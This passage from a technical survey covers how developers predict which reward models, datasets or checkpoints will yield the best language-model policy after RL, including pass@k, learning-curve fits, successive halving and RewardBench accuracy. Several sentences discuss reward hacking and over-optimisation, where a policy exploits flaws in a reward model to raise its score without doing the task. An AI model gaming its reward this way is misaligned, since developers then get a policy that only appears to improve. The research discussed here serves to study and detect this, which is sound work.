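Here $\theta(D_i;\lambda)$ is the model trained on dataset $D_i$ with settings $\lambda$, and $\ell_{\text{val}}$ is its loss on held-out text. A proxy run with one fixed $\lambda$ leaves out the inner minimisation.

The most important setting was the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a public web dataset, and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. The original dataset gave lower loss and higher benchmark accuracy at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version was better on both at a slightly higher rate.

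A single update shows how this can happen. With learning rate $\eta$, the held-out loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta\ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla\ell^{\top} H\,\nabla\ell$$

where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the training loss, $\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}$ the gradient of the held-out loss, and $H$ the matrix of the held-out loss's second derivatives. The first term measures how well the dataset's updates point in a useful direction. The second measures the effect of curvature, which usually makes large steps less effective, and it grows with the square of the learning rate. Suppose the two products are 2 and 8 for dataset A, and 1.5 and 2 for dataset B. At a learning rate of 0.1, the loss falls by 0.16 with A and 0.14 with B, so A looks better. At 0.2, it falls by 0.24 with A and 0.26 with B.

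Wang and colleagues therefore propose training the proxy models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual, so that the first term dominates. They tested this on 23 datasets, with proxies of 70 to 125 million parameters and larger target models of up to 1 billion, tuning the target's settings separately for each dataset. At the usual learning rates, the Spearman correlation between the proxy and target rankings was below 0.75. At rates under 0.0001, it was above 0.92 for all three kinds of proxy. They also found that if a team used proxies trained at the usual rates to choose a few datasets for full testing, the target's loss could end up more than 0.25 higher than with the best dataset, which is a large difference in pretraining.

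Experiments comparing reward models also usually keep the learning rate fixed. This can make the comparison uneven under RLOO, because the spread of a reward model's scores acts as a learning rate too. Razin and colleagues reduced the problem by putting all their reward models on the same scale before training. Using a very small learning rate is a less promising solution for RL, because it suppresses the effects of large changes to the model, including over-optimisation, which a developer needs to see. A reward model could do best over many tiny steps and still be one that the policy later learns to exploit.

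### Predicting which starting model will do best after RL

Researchers have had more success with a related problem, predicting which of several starting models will be best after RL. In these experiments, a program assigns the reward by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem, so the reward is computed the same way for every candidate.

The simplest predictor is accuracy before RL, or pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. To estimate it for a set of $M$ problems, a researcher samples $n$ answers to each, counts the correct ones ($c_i$ for problem $i$), and works out how often $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ would all be wrong:

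$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\binom{n-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A problem that a model solves in 8 of 256 attempts has a pass@1 of 3% but a pass@64 of 90%. If the model never solves a problem, both are zero. The difference matters for GRPO because a group in which every answer is wrong provides no training signal. With groups of eight, about 22% of the groups for the first problem would contain at least one correct answer, compared with none for the second.

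Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and ran GRPO directly from checkpoints saved along the way. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL could raise pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from about 2% to 18%. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, both on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Bansal and colleagues plot this relation but give no correlation coefficient.

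The finding is useful but weaker than it looks. Later checkpoints are better at most things, so almost any measure of progress, even the number of tokens seen, would probably rise along with the final score. A high final score also doesn't imply a large gain from RL. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same text scored higher on MATH both before and after RL, but gained no more than the smaller model did. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining increased its gain. With some random seeds, runs from early checkpoints didn't improve at all, and Bansal and colleagues reported only the successful runs for those checkpoints.

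*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test by comparing versions of the same model with different supervised fine-tuning. It found two common cases in which a higher score after fine-tuning did not lead to a higher score after RL. Repeating the same examples raised Mistral-NeMo-12B's fine-tuning score for up to four epochs, but training beyond two epochs did not raise its score after RL. Training on the shortest worked solutions also raised fine-tuning scores quickly, but these models were clearly worse after RL than models trained on a random selection.

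They then compared predictors for choosing how many examples and epochs to use, and for choosing which examples to select. The table gives each predictor's Spearman correlation with the score after RL, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Choice | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
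| Which examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Which examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss, measured on fine-tuning examples that the model hasn't seen, rises when a model starts to memorise its training data, so it detects excessive repetition that pass@1 misses. It doesn't work for comparing different sets of training examples, because the loss then also depends on how closely each set resembles the held-out examples.

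A measure that ranked the versions well did not always predict their scores well. To compare choices of examples and epochs for Mistral-NeMo-12B, Kang and colleagues fitted a line to half the versions and used it to predict the scores of the rest. Pass@64 explained only 57% of the variation on average, despite its rank correlation of 0.92. Qwen3-4B was an exception for a different reason: fine-tuning greatly improved its score, but its versions scored so similarly after RL that there was little difference to predict.

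Measuring pass@64 takes a lot of compute, though less than the RL runs. Kang and colleagues sampled 256 answers to every problem, while a single RL run took up to five days and they did at least four runs for each version. The whole study used more than a million GPU-hours. It covers only mathematics and GRPO, so it doesn't show whether pass@64 works when the reward comes from a learned reward model.

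The pretraining checkpoint with the best scores may not be the best one after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a public 1-billion-parameter model. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before instruction tuning, but afterwards it was up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. This put it roughly level with a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens.

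Springer and colleagues attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to change. In experiments with much smaller models, they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, and the noise did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained. Beyond some point, the extra damage outweighed the benefit of further pretraining. They saw no such decline in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo at up to 3 trillion tokens, so a developer who used the small model as a proxy would have stopped pretraining the larger one too early. They didn't test RL.

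### Predicting the value of a teacher

Pass@k and held-out loss measure the policy being trained, so developers can use them to compare policies that train on the same reward. A developer choosing a reward model keeps the starting policy fixed and varies the reward model. If ten reward models are each paired with the same starting policy, pass@64 is identical for all ten pairs and can't rank the reward models.

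Pass@k can show whether the policy produces good answers for RL to reinforce. But when the reward comes from a learned reward model, the policy moves towards the responses that score highest, whether or not they are good. If one of 64 responses is excellent but the reward model scores a worse one higher, the excellent response may never become more likely. A predictor of a reward model's usefulness therefore has to use that model's own scores. Training a small policy against the reward model uses those scores, and also captures how the policy's responses, and the reward model's errors on them, change during RL.

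### Ranking reward models with a small policy

*Personalized RewardBench* used this approach, with a policy of half a billion parameters. Its ranking of reward models may not hold for a larger policy, since Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model can change with the starting policy. But their policies differed in family and earlier training as well as size, so size may not have been the cause.

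Two studies from 2026 give more direct evidence. The first, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), trained policies to write stories. Its reward models were judges, language models that read two stories and state which is better. An Answer-Only judge gives its verdict immediately, while a Thinking judge writes out its reasoning first. The policies were trained with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and the judge picks the better one. The ground truth came from a separate judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes on stories.

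Raychev and colleagues paired 4-billion-parameter judges of both kinds with policies of four sizes. They rated the policies on the Elo scale used in chess. The table shows the Answer-Only judge's lead when each run is taken at its best point.

| Policy size | Answer-Only lead (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
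| 8 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

A developer who wanted to train the 8-billion-parameter policy would have chosen the right judge after testing on the 1.7-billion or the 4-billion one. The result for the smallest policy slightly favoured the other judge, but its interval includes zero, so the sensible conclusion would have been that the test couldn't separate the two. Choosing the wrong judge could have made a large difference, since a lead of 302 points on the usual Elo scale means winning about 85% of comparisons. The small policies were a better guide here than ranking accuracy, which favoured the Thinking judge.

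The small policies' results also did not indicate when training with the Thinking judge would start to make the larger policies worse. The two smallest policies were still near their best when the recorded training ended, at about step 460, but the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. A developer who used the small runs to decide how long to train the large one would have trained it far past its best point.

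This test compared only two candidates, and the intervals don't include the variation between repeated training runs. The ground-truth judge was an Answer-Only model from the same family, so it may have favoured the Answer-Only candidate. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare stories from two pairs of 4-billion-parameter policies, it preferred the Answer-Only versions in 42 of 80 cases, too few to show whether the first judge was biased.

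The second study shows a clear reversal. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to plan trips by searching for flights, hotels and other services. The rewards were written rules instead of learned models. SUM gave credit for each constraint the plan met and for complete success. MACRO gave credit only for meeting all the constraints in a category and for complete success. SUCCESS rewarded only plans that met every constraint, and CURRICULUM began as SUM and ended as SUCCESS. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test requests for which each policy produced a fully successful plan.

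| Reward | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUM | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| MACRO | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| SUCCESS | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| CURRICULUM | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

CURRICULUM was best for both smaller policies and worst for the largest. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy's ranking agreed with the 7-billion-parameter policy's on only two of the six pairs, and the 3-billion-parameter policy's ranking agreed on only one. Their Spearman correlations with the largest policy's ranking were −0.4 and −0.8. Wu and colleagues explain that small models have trouble identifying which of many steps led to success and benefit from staged guidance, whereas the largest model learns well from the simpler SUM.

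The reversal did less harm than you would expect from these correlations. The 7-billion-parameter policy started at 19.7% and gained 43.1 points with SUM and 37.3 with CURRICULUM. Choosing CURRICULUM would therefore have lost 13% of the gain from SUM, which is its selection regret. The differences at the smallest size are also weak evidence, because only 1.8 points separated SUM from CURRICULUM, and a score near 35% on 1,000 test requests has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

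Other features of RL do seem to carry over between model sizes. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that one training recipe improved as predictably on a much larger model as on one with 8 billion parameters. *SimHack* (2026) describes a method for predicting when a policy will begin to show detectable reward hacking, which is raising its reward without doing the task properly. The method's predictions and its ranking of training recipes by risk held up across model sizes. Both results concern training recipes, and neither shows that a ranking of reward models carries over.

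*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* points out that researchers have to check any extrapolation across sizes with runs at the larger size, so experiments on small policies alone aren't enough. A convincing test would train policies of several sizes against a dozen or more learned reward models and report how well the ranking of the reward models at each size predicts their ranking at the next. Shang and colleagues' design has about the right number of reward models (13), with four starting policies.

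Until someone runs such a test, a small policy is safer for eliminating reward models than for choosing the winner. Zhou and colleagues used a similar approach in architecture search, giving every network a short training run and continuing only with the promising ones. A developer could drop the reward models that do worse than the best one on a small policy by more than the noise between runs, then test the rest on a larger policy. With the trip-planning rewards, this rule would have kept SUM after the first stage, even though it ranked third.

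Using a smaller policy reduces computation less when the reward model is large, because the reward model still has to score every response. As a rough guide, processing a token takes two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. Suppose each token passes through the policy once for generation and once for training, and also once through the reference policy and once through the reward model. With 8 billion parameters in each model, this takes about 96 billion operations per token. Shrinking the policy and reference policy to 0.6 billion parameters lowers the total to 22 billion, which is about 4.4 times less computation for a policy 13 times smaller. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the same change lowers the total only from 220 billion to 146 billion, so the small run still needs about two-thirds as much computation as the large one.

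## Extrapolating learning curves from the start of a run

A developer can also save compute by keeping the full-size policy and shortening its training. A learning curve plots a model's performance against the amount of training, and its early part often suggests how the rest will go. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the policy against each candidate reward model for a fraction of the full run, recording a score at regular intervals.
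2. Fit a family of curves to each run's scores.
3. Extend the fitted curves to the end of the planned run.
4. Stop the runs with the worst predicted results and continue the others.

Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguish two uses of such forecasts. One is early stopping, which ends a run that has little left to gain. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), for example, Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO rose from 81.7% to 94.6% on GSM8K in 100 steps and gained only about 0.2 points in the next 150. Li, Branke and Doan (2026), in *Cost-aware Stopping and Benchmarking for Evolutionary Optimization*, propose stopping once the predicted gain from another round of search has failed to exceed its cost for several rounds in a row.

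Early discarding ends a run that is unlikely to beat the best alternative, even if the run is still improving. A developer needs this when choosing between reward models.

### Fitting a curve

A common choice of curve is a power law with an asymptote, the level that performance approaches but never reaches:

$$y(t) = c - a\,t^{-\alpha}$$

Here $t$ is the number of training steps, $c$ is the asymptote, $a$ sets how far below it the curve starts, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the gap closes. Suppose a policy scores 40% at step 25, 55% at step 100 and 62.5% at step 400. Each time the number of steps quadruples, the gain halves, from 15 points to 7.5. The next gain should be 3.75 points, giving 66.25% at step 1,600, and the asymptote $c$ is 70%.

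Small measurement errors can change this forecast a lot. If the score at step 400 had been one point higher, at 63.5%, the same calculation would give 68.3% at step 1,600 and an asymptote of 74.6%. Repeated evaluations of the same language model can easily differ by a point, so a forecast should include a range as well as a best guess.

No single formula fits every run, either. In 2015 Domhan and colleagues proposed a weighted mixture of several curves $f_k$, each with its own parameters $\theta_k$, plus random noise:

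$$y_t \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, f_k(t\mid\theta_k),\; \sigma^2\Big)$$

Domhan and colleagues' method considers many combinations of weights and parameters, and gives more influence to those that fit the observed scores well. It then produces a probability for each possible final score, so a developer can stop a run when its probability of beating the best finished run falls below, say, 5%. However, the method explores the combinations by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random sampling technique that is slow and has to start again for every new curve.

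Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, replaced the sampling with a neural network called LC-PFN. They generated up to 10 million artificial curves by mixing three formulas, the power law above and two others:

$$f_2(t) = u-(u-v)\,e^{-\kappa t^{\delta}}, \qquad f_3(t) = c-\frac{a}{\log(t+1)}$$

The first of these levels off exponentially, and the second levels off much more slowly. Adriaensen and colleagues cut each artificial curve at a random point and trained the network to predict the hidden part. The trained network reads the start of a real curve and outputs a probability distribution for each later point, without any fitting. It was more than 10,000 times faster than the sampling method and at least as accurate. They tested it on 20,000 real curves from 53 datasets. A stopping rule based on its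 forecasts made model selection two to six times faster on 45 of those datasets.

### Ranking runs without predicting their scores

As with proxy tasks, a developer who only wants the best reward model needs to rank the candidates correctly but doesn't need to predict their final scores accurately. One option is to train a network to rank partial learning curves directly, using the same pairwise loss used to train reward models.

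*LLMZero* (2026) has a language model make a similar comparison. Every 15 minutes, the language model compares the current RL run's curves with those of the best finished run and decides whether the current run is likely to overtake it. This method stopped 62.1% of runs early and saved an estimated 40% to 60% of the GPU time. The saving alone doesn't show how many of the stopped runs would have overtaken the best one.

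Successive halving is simpler still, because it makes no forecast at all. It trains every candidate briefly, drops the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats. Suppose a developer has eight reward models and a full run takes 200 steps:

| Round | Runs still training | Train up to step | Steps used in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 25 | 200 |
| 2 | 4 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
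| 4 | 1 | 200 | 100 |

The total is 500 steps, compared with 1,600 for eight full runs. The method assumes that learning curves mostly don't cross, which Adriaensen and colleagues call a crude heuristic. If the best reward model starts slowly and is fifth at step 25, successive halving drops it in the first round. The near-reversal between steps 25 and 200 in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that this is a real risk with reward models.

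### Tests on language model training

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test. It collected 682 real training runs, showed forecasters the first 20% of each, and compared their predictions with what happened. It measured skill as one minus the ratio of a method's error to the error from repeating the last observed value. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast as accurate as repeating that value scores 0. The table compares two curve-fitting methods with two language models, which read the observed values and, where stated, the run's settings, description and code.

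| Method | Loss curves (pretraining and fine-tuning) | RL curves (mostly reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Power-law fit | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| LC-PFN | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5, curve only | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5, curve and context | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, curve and context | 0.66 | 0.35 |

On loss curves, LC-PFN's error is more than 60% lower than that of a baseline that repeats the last value. On RL curves, it is only 13% lower, because reward is so noisy that the baseline is hard to beat. LC-PFN improves on the baseline by more when it is given more of each run. On a set of 90 RL questions, its error was 83% of the baseline's when given a fifth of each run and 59% when given half.

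Zhao and colleagues also simulated a developer choosing which of a group of comparable runs to continue, using forecasts made from the first 20% of each run. In two sets of pretraining runs, continuing only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first gave a final loss that exceeded the best by no more than 1% of the range between the best and worst runs. To do as well by continuing the runs that were ahead at the 20% point, the developer would have had to continue a quarter of the runs in one set and half in the other. In the RL groups, forecasts did no better than continuing the runs that were ahead, so the evidence so far gives developers little reason to prefer forecasts to successive halving for RL.

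The same experiments show that a model can rank runs reasonably well without predicting scores accurately. Without seeing any of the curve, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted losses less accurately than using the last value at the 20% mark as the prediction. But in a separate test on groups of 20 pretraining or fine-tuning runs, its predictions from the settings alone put the final losses in roughly the right order, with Spearman correlations between 0.61 and 0.82.

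### Curves that dip, cross or get worse

Mohr and van Rijn describe a learning curve as well behaved if its improvement only ever slows down. They report that most curves in supervised learning fit this description, but their survey leaves out RL curves, and even supervised learning has several kinds of exception:

- In double descent, the error falls, rises and falls again, so adding data or training can temporarily make a model worse.
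- A curve can have a plateau in the middle. During warm-up, for instance, when the learning rate is still increasing, a flat curve doesn't mean that training has finished. In Zhao and colleagues' pretraining runs, LC-PFN's error was 44% of the last-value error when warm-up filled at least half of the observed part, compared with 32% for runs whose learning rate was already declining gradually.
- Two curves can cross, so that the early leader finishes behind.
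- A curve can oscillate and then settle at a poor level.

RL runs can also fail in ways specific to RL, such as when reward collapses or the policy suddenly moves far from the reference policy. Zhao and colleagues tested whether such failures could be predicted early enough from the logs, using 100 failed runs and 200 healthy ones. With false alarms allowed on 20% of healthy runs, the best general detector caught 41% of the failures. A threshold on KL divergence caught 51%, but this result is partly circular because 38 of the failures were defined by their KL divergence.

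Learning curves can cross enough to largely reverse the initial ranking of models. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compares five checkpoints from one model's supervised fine-tuning, with three random seeds for each. Pass@1 before RL had a Spearman correlation of about −0.75 with the best pass@10 reached during GRPO, so checkpoints that scored higher at the start tended to reach lower peaks. The direction depends on which models are compared, since Kang and colleagues found positive correlations of about 0.7 in their experiments.

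Some changes don't show in the early part of a curve. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small language models, half of them with a code change that froze some of the weights from step 150, after the observed part of the run. The model in the lead at the 20% mark finished ahead in only 46% of 36 pairs, about what guessing would give. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which had a description of the change, correctly predicted the outcome of all 36. A flaw in a reward model can also stay hidden until the policy exploits it, but no description of the flaw is available beforehand.

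### Sigmoid fits for RL

With enough training, some RL runs become much more predictable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the share of held-out mathematics problems a policy solves after $C$ GPU-hours:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the point at which the policy has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the rise is.

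The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass over the training problems, because early progress is often unstable and doesn't follow the sigmoid. In the largest test, the researchers fitted a sigmoid to an 8-billion-parameter policy's results up to 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued training the policy to 100,000. The sigmoid predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the policy eventually solves every problem. Starting the power-law fit at 5,000 GPU-hours changed its prediction to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645.

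The fit also worked for shorter runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, using the first 8,000. In both cases the researchers had to complete half of the run before extrapolating, compared with 20% in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The ceilings from three repeated runs differed by up to 0.015, so the researchers treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise. This method therefore couldn't separate reward models whose policies would finish within 0.02 of each other.

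A fitted ceiling can reveal a run that starts slowly but ends well. The study gives these values for two batch sizes:

| Batch size | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) | $B$ | Ceiling $A$ | Share of possible gain made by 8,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 90% |
| 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 37% |

The last column follows from the formula. At 8,000 GPU-hours the smaller batch is well ahead, but the larger one has a higher ceiling and eventually overtakes it. Successive halving at 8,000 GPU-hours would therefore drop the better run. Extrapolating with a sigmoid might avoid this mistake, but the values for the larger batch come from a fit to 50,000 GPU-hours, and a fit to the first 8,000 would have had to extrapolate most of the curve.

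The extrapolations held only for stable training recipes. A version of GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as a growing share of responses hit the length limit before finishing. Across the study, training usually broke down once this share reached 10% to 15%, which makes it a useful warning sign that isn't visible in the score curve.

Later work has found limits even in stable runs. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and another copy on mathematics and coding. They fitted each run up to step 200 and continued it to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Besides the sigmoid, they tried a curve with no ceiling:

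$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}}\log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

where $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of compute. Up to step 200, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the one without a ceiling, while the mixed run levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Cheng and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy, that both formulas approximate the true curve over a limited range. A good fit to the early data therefore can't show which of them to extend. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also replaces the sigmoid with a simpler local fit for runs that haven't begun to level off.

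The forecasts were also less reliable outside the main subject of training. They were generally accurate on mathematics benchmarks but often wrong on coding and planning. This matters for reward models because developers usually want a policy to improve at many kinds of task at once.

### Which curve to extrapolate

In these sigmoid experiments, a program checks each answer, so the reward used in training closely matches the quality the researchers want. With a learned reward model, proxy reward and ground truth reward can follow different curves. Proxy reward is therefore a poor basis for comparing reward models, even though it is the obvious curve to extrapolate, since training already computes it.

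One problem is that reward models can score on different scales. *RLPF* (2026), which compares several reward definitions for training a model to write fast code, cautions against comparing the heights of their reward curves. Suppose proxy reward rises from 2 to 5 with reward model A and from 0.3 to 0.5 with B. If the scores of the starting policy's responses have a standard deviation of 3 under A and 0.1 under B, the gains are one standard deviation for A and two for B. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the curves on a common scale, but B's larger gain doesn't show that B is better, because B may be easier to exploit.

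Even when rewards are on the same scale, a higher training reward need not mean a better policy. *CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on seven different selections of mathematics problems, then tested the resulting policies on separate benchmarks. In every run, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. The table shows four of the selections, with benchmark accuracy in percent.

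| Training problems | Final training reward | GSM8K | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen using reward curves from earlier training | 0.775 | 85.4 | 21.2 |
| Random tenth of the main pool | 0.470 | 83.8 | 19.6 |
| Tenth that least activated the model's reasoning-related components | 0.265 | 85.8 | 22.5 |
| Whole main pool | 0.200 | 83.7 | 17.5 |

Training reward and benchmark accuracy had a correlation of −0.18 across all the runs and 0.03 across the averages for the seven selections. A developer who stopped the runs with the lowest reward would have dropped the selection with the best results on both of these benchmarks.

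Much of the mismatch is probably because some selections of problems are harder than others, so policies earn less reward on them whatever they learn. The experiment varied the problems and kept the reward rule fixed, so it doesn't directly test reward models. But comparisons between reward models are likely to be at least as unreliable, because the rule itself changes from run to run.

The alternative is to extrapolate ground truth reward. The developer saves the policy at intervals, has an independent judge or benchmark score each saved copy, and fits a curve to those scores. This puts all the candidates on the same scale, and the curve tracks what the developer wants to predict. But each score requires a separate evaluation, so there are fewer data points, and noise in any one of them can shift the forecast by several points, as in the power-law example.

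The usual curves also can't describe over-optimisation, where ground truth reward peaks and then falls. A power law or sigmoid fitted to a rising score can only keep rising or level off, and LC-PFN's training data excluded every curve that ended below its starting point. Ground truth reward for Raychev and colleagues' largest policy began to fall after about 130 steps, but a forecast made at step 100 would have shown further improvement. Gao and colleagues' formula for over-optimisation does allow for a fall.

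*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids extrapolating a score by extrapolating the policy itself. A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. The method takes the logits $l_{t_0}$ and $l_{t_1}$ from two saved checkpoints and extends the line between them to a later step $t'$:

$$l_{t'} = l_{t_0} + \frac{t'-t_0}{t_1-t_0}\,(l_{t_1}-l_{t_0})$$

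For example, to forecast the logits at step 400 from checkpoints at steps 100 and 200, a developer adds three times the change between the checkpoints to the logits from step 100. The developer can then generate responses from the extrapolated policy and have any judge score them. On four mathematics and coding benchmarks, extrapolated policies averaged 46.7%, compared with 44.8% for ordinary RL. The higher score is useful to someone who wants a better policy, but it also means that the method didn't reproduce the policy that training would have produced. The rewards came from checkable answers, so these results don't show whether logits keep changing linearly once a policy starts to exploit a learned reward model.

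### How much training remains

All of these methods shorten policy training, but none of them avoids it, because every candidate needs its own partial RL run. If the developer trains $n$ policies for a fraction $p$ of the full run and then finishes $m$ of them, the cost as a share of $n$ full runs is

$$p + (1-p)\,\frac{m}{n}$$

With ten reward models, running the first 20% of each RL run and then finishing only one takes 28% of the compute needed to finish all ten. If the forecast needs half of each run, as in the sigmoid tests, the share is 55%. Adding candidates lowers these shares only slightly, since they can never fall below $p$, the fraction of each run used for the forecast. A developer with fifty reward models would still need the compute of almost eleven full RL runs to forecast from the 20% mark, or more than twenty-five to forecast from the halfway point.

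## Ranking accuracy on labelled comparisons

Ranking accuracy requires no policy training, not even the shortened runs that learning-curve methods need. For $n$ labelled comparisons, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, it is

$$\text{accuracy}(r)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_{c,i})>r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a reward model that guesses at random scores about 50%. Testing a reward model on the original RewardBench takes 5,970 forward passes, two for each comparison.

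### How accuracy became the standard measure

Accuracy is a natural measure for reward models because developers train them to rank responses. The Bradley–Terry loss falls as the preferred response's score rises above the rejected one's, so a developer only has to set aside some preference data and check how often the preferred response scores higher. In practice, many developers used test sets from a few older preference datasets. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *RewardBench* that labellers disagreed too often for accuracy on these sets to rise above 60% to 70%, and that several newer datasets had no test set at all.

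RewardBench uses pairs with a checkable reason for preferring one response, such as working code and the same code with a bug, so a good reward model should get every pair right. It has four main sections: Chat, Chat Hard (trick questions and subtly different instructions), Safety and Reasoning. The overall score averages the section accuracies and gives half weight to a fifth section made from the older test sets. For ArmoRM, the best public reward model in the original results, the calculation is

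$$\frac{96.9+76.8+92.2+97.3+0.5\times 74.3}{4.5}=89.0$$

Reward models with similar average scores can differ widely in individual categories. Eurus-RM-7B and Starling-RM-34B scored 81.6 and 81.4 overall, but Eurus was eight points better on Chat Hard and seven points worse on Safety.

Lambert and colleagues tested more than 80 reward models on RewardBench and published a leaderboard, which gave developers a quick way to compare them. They wrote that a crucial next step was to find out how the scores related to usefulness in RL. RewardBench 2, a harder successor by Malik and colleagues, still measures accuracy.

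Accuracy ignores how far apart two scores are. It also counts every error equally, although some errors do the policy little harm, as Shang and colleagues point out.

### Ten reward models with corrupted labels

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimising a policy against it. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs, swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a different share of the pairs for each. They then optimised the same language model against each reward model, once by PPO without a KL penalty and once by best-of-N with 1,280 responses per prompt.

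Each of the ten reward models served as the ground truth once, with the other nine as candidates. This gave 90 combinations from only ten PPO runs, but the results aren't independent because they reuse the same ten policies. For each combination, accuracy was the share of RewardBench pairs on which the candidate and the ground truth model scored the same response higher.

To measure the outcome, Wen and colleagues defined the normalised drop ratio:

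$$\text{NDR}=\frac{J(\pi_r)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_G)-J(\pi_0)}$$

$J$ is a policy's average ground truth reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi_r$ is the policy optimised against the candidate, and $\pi_G$ is a policy optimised with the same settings against the ground truth model. Suppose the starting policy averages 1.0, the candidate's policy 2.5 and the ground truth model's policy 3.0. The ratio is 1.5/2.0 = 0.75, so optimising against the candidate gave 75% of the gain from optimising against the ground truth model. A higher ratio is better, despite the word "drop".

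The numerator is the candidate's downstream RL value. The denominator is the same for every candidate with the same ground truth, so dividing by it doesn't change their order. The division only puts results from different ground truths on a common scale.

| Agreement between accuracy and outcome | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
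| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate candidate | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The Kendall correlations imply, by the formula for decision accuracy, that ranking candidates by accuracy put about 83% of pairs in the right order for best-of-N and 73% for PPO. Wen and colleagues calculated the mean reciprocal rank by taking the most accurate candidate for each ground truth, finding its policy's rank among the nine, and averaging one divided by that rank. Always picking the best would score 1, always picking the second best 0.5, and picking at random 0.31. Accuracy is therefore much better than chance, but with PPO the most accurate reward model often isn't the best one.

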